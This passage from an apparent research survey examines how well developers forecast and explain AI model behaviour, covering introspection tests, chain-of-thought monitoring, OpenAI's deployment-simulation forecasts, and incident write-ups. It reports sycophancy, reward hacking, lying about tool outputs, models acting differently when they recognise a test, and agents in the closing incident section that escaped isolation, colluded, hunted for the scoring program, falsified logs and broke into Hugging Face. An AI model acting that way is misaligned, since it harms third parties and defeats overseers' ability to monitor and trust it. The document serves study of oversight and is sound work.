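To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection before it wrote the word, and then identify the concept. If it had already written the word, it might have inferred from its own output that something was wrong.

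Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. Anthropic's publicly available Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are unlikely to be guesses. The injections also did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it agreeable.

But the model failed on most trials, even though the prompt had explained that researchers might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up the rest of what it said, including any claims about how the injection felt.

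In a related experiment, Lindsey forced the model to say an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant to use the word, and it gave a reason why the word had come to mind. The model's claim about its intention depended on its internal state, as a real report should, but the reason was made up.

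Later studies have replicated the main effect but questioned how much it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found the effect in large open models, but those models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also report moderate detection with no false positives. They attribute the ability largely to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training may also limit the ability. Suppressing the activations associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

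A model's denial can also be wrong. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Testing the model without that information would have suggested that it had almost no ability to detect injected concepts.

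Training can improve these reports much further. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect brief injections with 85% accuracy and no false positives, including injections of concepts it had not seen in training.

Noticing an injected concept is still much easier than explaining a decision. Experimenters inject a single strong pattern that is out of place, whereas the causes of an ordinary answer may be spread across many features that fit the context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that models can report only a small part of their processing. Even a model that detected every injection might therefore still wrongly say that it adds by carrying digits. Barez and colleagues treat models' self-interpretation as a research approach in its own right, but they pair it with procedures for validating the models'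 reports. Developers can compare such reports with readings from natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens, although those readings can be wrong too.

### How far developers can rely on written reasoning

Chains of thought should be most informative on tasks that a model cannot do without them. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it writes something. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model working through a complicated attack on a computer system would probably have to do the same, and some of its plan would then be in the text. The hint test provides little evidence about such tasks, because a model can choose option B on a professor's recommendation without writing any steps.

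A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it may remain highly informative for monitoring even when it does not exactly match the model's computation. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a developer can investigate even if the model has not listed every influence on its decision. Reasoning text has helped in practice, for example when investigators read the agents' reasoning after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

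The case against relying on a model's written reasoning is strongest for faults that require little reasoning, such as flattery or a bias towards one political party. A model can favour the user's opinion in a single step and then write a respectable argument for it. Training can also produce a bad habit that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. In the Anthropic study, according to Young, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Finding nothing wrong in that reasoning would therefore have given a developer little reassurance.

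Written reasoning can also become more or less informative from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less informative to monitors. In Young's experiment, by contrast, DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged hints about 15 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-R1. Developers who use written reasoning as a safeguard therefore need to reassess how informative it is for each new model.

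## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer can test how well it knows a model without explaining the model's behaviour. It predicts how often the model will misbehave, releases it, and compares the prediction with what happened. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study in which it did this for models in its GPT-5 series, using a method called deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

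The method replays old conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose recent conversations with the current model at random. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated search of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
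4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The rate among the simulated replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer conversations that people had with the current model. It measures the share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour, and uses this to predict the share after release. The two shares can differ because people may use a new model differently, and because no simulation reproduces the live product exactly. The new model also writes only one reply per conversation, so the user never reacts to it. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

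The researchers measure the gap between two rates r₁ and r₂ as a ratio:

multiplicative error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is wrong by a factor of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20. A ratio is useful here because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so an error of 10 per 100,000 would be small at the top of that range but about five times the real rate at the bottom. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers add half a case to every count.

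The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories, including harassment and encouraging emotional dependence, concern harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The sample left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

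OpenAI made forecasts for three of the four releases, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective because both models were already in use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests consist of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers checked how often each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the nine content categories these tests cover. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual tests were right in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism. The models had failed none of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not show a change.

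This is encouraging, but 13 cases is a small sample, and only four came from the GPT-5.4 forecast. The 92% also depends on leaving out small changes, which the key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omit. Across all 27 comparisons, simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the usual tests in 16 (59%).

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Over the 60 pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may arise because some faults are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, so a forecast of no change would have done almost as well by this measure.

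The researchers had registered a hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this assumption. They scored each forecast rate p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies and K is the number that misbehaved. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two times in three.

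Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's observed rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's observed rate | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
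| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation correctly predicted this increase. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by more than half, but that rate rose. The score gives more weight to common faults, so these two results almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

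Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. A forecast of little change is also weak reassurance, as the figures for emotional reliance show.

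There may also be a limit to how accurate a single forecast can be, because in a typical category the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation probably came from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions after release.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

OpenAI already had a grader for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search, but its forecast of the rate for GPT-5.4 was still too low by a factor of 21. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only about 3.

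To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had already had with it. In a perfect simulation, r_c(5.4 → 5.4) would equal the real rate r_c(5.4), apart from chance variation. Any larger gap must come from differences between the simulation and the live product. They then compared r_c(5.4 → 5.4) with r_c(5.4 → 5.2) to measure the effect of using older conversations.

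Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that without such differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That estimate uses data from a release that had already happened, so the next release will be a better test. They accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

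Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the search in step 3 can find new faults. The researchers ran the search on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and report that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none.

A fault at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. The researchers assumed that their search would catch any fault that appeared at least 10 times. One retrospective success with a fairly common fault is weak evidence for that assumption.

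### Who checked the forecasts

OpenAI's own researchers wrote the forecasts and ran the simulation, one of its models graded the replies, and the company holds the private conversations used to check the forecasts. But the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered the new forecasts shown in the table. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

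The paper reports results for both sets of forecasts. The March forecasts did not convincingly beat either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or the usual tests (p = 0.13). The April forecasts convincingly beat the usual tests (p = 0.006) but not the no-change assumption (p = 0.20). The researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the results were p = 0.66 against the no-change assumption and p = 0.047 against the usual tests.

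The researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the advantage over the usual tests as confirmed. The strongest results for GPT-5.4 therefore come from forecasts that OpenAI made without knowing the outcomes, but after the model was in use.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of being much harder than ordinary tests for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each group of ordinary tests, including coding, mathematics and alignment tests, it classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It classed only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

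A model may recognise a test when asked but never consider the question while working on a task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chains of thought. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, in 62% to 76% of the alignment runs and 0.12% of real conversations. These measures miss awareness that a model never puts into words, which researchers found in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6.

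To see why this matters, suppose a model recognises a share q of its test runs. Let b₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test and b₀ the rate when it does not. The test then measures:

q·b₁ + (1 − q)·b₀

If the model recognises 99% of tests as tests (q = 0.99), only about 10 runs in 1,000 provide evidence about b₀, the rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test, which matters most for users. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. A developer should then expect an average of 0.5 failures in 1,000 runs and would see none about 61% of the time, even though the model would misbehave in one real conversation in twenty. Running many more tests of the same kind would mostly provide more evidence about b₁, the rate when the model does recognise a test.

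The example assumes that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail test. A developer who has measured only whether the model recognises tests does not know how much its behaviour changes as a result.

### Agents and outside auditors

It is harder to replay the work of an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the forecast is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

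They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real ending to each task over a simulated one. It mistook simulated endings made without the extra help for real ones 11.6% of the time, and those made with all of it 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still notice differences. One reply in a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises can prompt a model to mention a test in its reasoning, even in real use.

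*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders, who cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, can use WildChat instead. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to share them and received free access to ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared with WildChat at roughly the real rate. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to work with tools, which is rare in these old and mostly short conversations.

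Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four laboratories. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This may be because both methods mainly detect ordinary faults, such as invented facts, and reveal little about rare and serious ones. The judge was an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll say may have biased the results towards other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

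Both researchers work at OpenAI, so this is not an outside replication. An independent group could use WildChat to forecast any model's behaviour, but only the developer would have the real conversations needed to check the forecast.

### Failures too rare to appear in a trial run

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a trial of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a million conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. A service with 100 million conversations could still have up to about 300 failures.

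A trial run usually records only whether each reply was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the bad behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times and complies once, the estimated probability is 0.0001. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful text directly.

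The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that the most dangerous queries follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, which implies:

−log Q(n) = k·n^(−s)

Here k and s are positive constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten most dangerous queries in a small sample and extend it to larger values of n.

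Suppose that Q(100) is 10^−6 (1 in a million) and Q(1,000) is 10^−4 (1 in 10,000). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this law it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast is about 10^−2.7 (1 in 460) for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8 (1 in 60) for the worst of 100,000. A developer whose small test produced no failures would therefore have reason to expect failures at a larger scale.

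Many small risks can add up. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all queries, where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits a failure. A million queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

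The researchers also tested questions where the model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, and varied the instructions that told it what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast matters most.

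A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is much less precise than scaling laws for loss, but it is useful to a developer who has seen no failures. The experiments forecast failures over at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample, and both sets of queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The method also needs a definition of the failure and enough near misses to show a trend. If a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, as some of the models trained on insecure code did, queries without the trigger may give no warning.

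### Predicting success on a single task

Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and several other institutions have tried to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task by comparing the task's demands with the model's abilities (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*).

Researchers wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's minds. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on a scale for each demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more for the highest. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, excluding questions with higher demands on other scales.

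Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. This explains the failure in terms of the task's demands, but does not identify the training or internal computation behind the weakness.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each language model, using the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A benchmark average would score 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones.

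*Nature* later published a version of the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and its AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. AUROC and accuracy are different measures. Predicting that GPT-4o would always succeed would have been 71% accurate.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) provides some separate support for this general approach. It estimates the abilities of 41 models from one benchmark and uses those estimates to predict their success on individual questions from another, with average AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86.

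On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues' forecasts lost the most accuracy for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. They attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. That shortage has continued. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates 19,535 benchmark questions on a related set of abilities and finds none that requires level 5 in any of them. Forecasts for newer and stronger models are therefore likely to be least certain on the hardest tasks.

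Ability profiles also do not measure what a model tends to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these tendencies, or propensities, as well. A model that is good at understanding people's minds could use that skill to help or deceive a user, and its ability profile would be the same in both cases.

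## Incidents and what developers could explain afterwards

When something goes wrong, developers can learn of a fault in their model that nobody had tried to forecast. A good incident report describes which tests the developer ran and how it looked for the cause. Four incidents involving OpenAI's models range from a silly verbal habit to an attack on another company. The useful questions about each are what OpenAI expected, what its tests found, how long it took to identify a cause, and whether it found that cause in the model's training, internal computation or stated reasons.

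### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance. But the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing an update to GPT-4o. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no pre-release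 test measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

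OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a forum post that quotes the statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On 2 May it gave more detail. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

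An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). At 70% it still wins, by 0.1. At 60% the flattering reply wins by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. Two changes can therefore combine to produce this result even if neither would do so alone.

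OpenAI published this explanation within a week of completing the release, and it is plausible. But the company called it an "early assessment" and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the new signal. The explanation covers training but not the model's internal computation.

It may also explain why the A/B test was so reassuring. OpenAI measures thumbs-up clicks, among other things, in such tests. If training had taught the model to win users' approval, it would score well on a test that counted approval. A larger test of the same kind would have measured approval more precisely without correcting this bias.

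The episode is weak evidence that the behaviour was unpredictable, because OpenAI already had a name for the fault and some of its testers sensed that something was wrong. A test for sycophancy might well have caught it. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the measurements look good.

### The goblins

OpenAI took much longer to explain a harmless habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find this especially alarming.

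Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

Researchers then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. This explained the habit in Nerdy responses but not in others, because OpenAI had applied that reward only when training the Nerdy personality. The researchers then tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy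 instructions. The habit had apparently spread beyond the conditions in which OpenAI rewarded it, much as training on insecure code affected models' answers on other subjects.

OpenAI also reuses some of a model's answers as training examples, which may have spread the habit further. The examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times. The researchers found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

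This explanation has better support than the one for flattery, because OpenAI directly measured how much the reward signal favoured mentions of goblins. The drop in mentions after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 is weak evidence about the reward, because most of them came from that personality and would have disappeared with it whatever the original cause.

A stronger test would be to train a model without the reward and the affected examples. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model could not serve as the test. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its use of the words rose again, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

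### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But agents found a way to communicate with each other and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

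The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

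OpenAI did not predict the attack, but its staff had seen some of the behaviour before. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI tightened access and resumed the tests on 7 July.

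According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warnings before the breach. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day, a week after the attack ended.

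### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The agents' chains of thought contain evidence of why they took part. METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason found in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the task, or access to it | 97 |
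| A solution to the task, or records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task required the agent to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But in their reasoning they assumed that a scoring program would read through their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for information about the program.

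That assumption was wrong. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their assumption would have been hard to guess from their actions alone, so their written reasoning was an important part of the explanation.

The reasoning is also evidence that the agents did not mistake the attack for part of the task. METR found that they often described it as out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

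METR warns that its analysis may contain errors. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

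The investigators did not have time to check the counts in the table carefully. Agents had also falsified records of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious cases. The investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. METR classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30%, though it says the motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to get a scoring program to accept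 them.

### What OpenAI found in the training

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had led to this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI is the only source for the explanation that attributes the Hugging Face incident to training.

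OpenAI's researchers searched records of past training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the software gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained access it was not supposed to have, changed the time and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and attempts to get around the limits of the test environment also became more common in one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious ones rose sharply.

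OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes the models carried this habit over to improvised channels, and that rewards then reinforced it.

These trends support OpenAI's explanation, but they do not show how much each cause contributed. The test conditions also mattered, since agents in preliminary experiments were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when OpenAI used the standing instructions and software from its public products. Both OpenAI and METR worked from what the agents wrote and did, so the internal computation behind the attack remains unexplained.

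### A release that OpenAI slowed

OpenAI had more warning about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests, the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began requiring Astra and similar models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them.

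OpenAI says it also strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, whether a user asks for it or the model attempts it unprompted. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra was much harder to trick into breaking the rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a result to act on because it already tested its most advanced models for hacking ability, but with GPT-4o it had no test for sycophancy and overruled the testers who were uneasy.

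A developer can reasonably slow a release because of such results even if it cannot explain them. But OpenAI said only that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, which is weaker than predicting that the model would do harm. The extra safeguards also make the warning hard to check, because if GPT-6 Astra causes no serious harm, the safeguards may have worked or the tests may have overestimated the danger.

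### Why incidents give no failure rate

These cases became public because something went wrong, or because OpenAI feared it would. Nobody writes an incident report when a developer correctly predicts that an update will be harmless, so counting incidents cannot show how often developers' predictions fail.

Suppose one developer's predictions about its models are right 99% of the time and another's are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that half of the wrong predictions become public, but only one in a thousand of the right ones. Wrong predictions would then make up about 83% of the public cases for the first developer and 98% for the second. Both public records would look very bad, although the second developer is wrong ten times as often.

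Some failures also stay hidden. Agents had been leaving each other messages during OpenAI's training since May 2026, but this became public only after a much more serious event. Mentions of goblins were easy to count because the word is unusual, but a slight bias in answers about medicine could affect far more people without anyone noticing a pattern.

OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models avoid much of this problem because the researchers listed the faults in advance and published their successes as well as failures such as calculator hacking. The forecasts are therefore a better guide to how often predictions fail, at least for the listed faults.

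Much of the evidence about the incidents comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see them. The parts that go against that interest are more credible, such as its admission that staff let a test continue after an alert. Its broader descriptions deserve more caution. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But its researchers found that cheating and serious unauthorised messages were becoming more common in training. OpenAI also says it is difficult to ensure that every training task is solvable, so impossible tasks may not be rare.

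METR was more independent, but it still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. It took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

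A problem is also easier to explain once developers know what to look for. Once OpenAI knew about the word "goblin", it could check which reward signals favoured that word. To find the problem beforehand, it might have had to compare 10,000 words with 50 signals, which is 500,000 comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand gave a false alarm, staff would have had about 500 false alarms to investigate, most of them about harmless words.

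Some of the agents' behaviour in July was much easier to foresee. By the end of June, OpenAI staff had seen agents leave messages and get online, so they had reason to expect more of both. An organised attack by hundreds of agents on another company was harder to foresee. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

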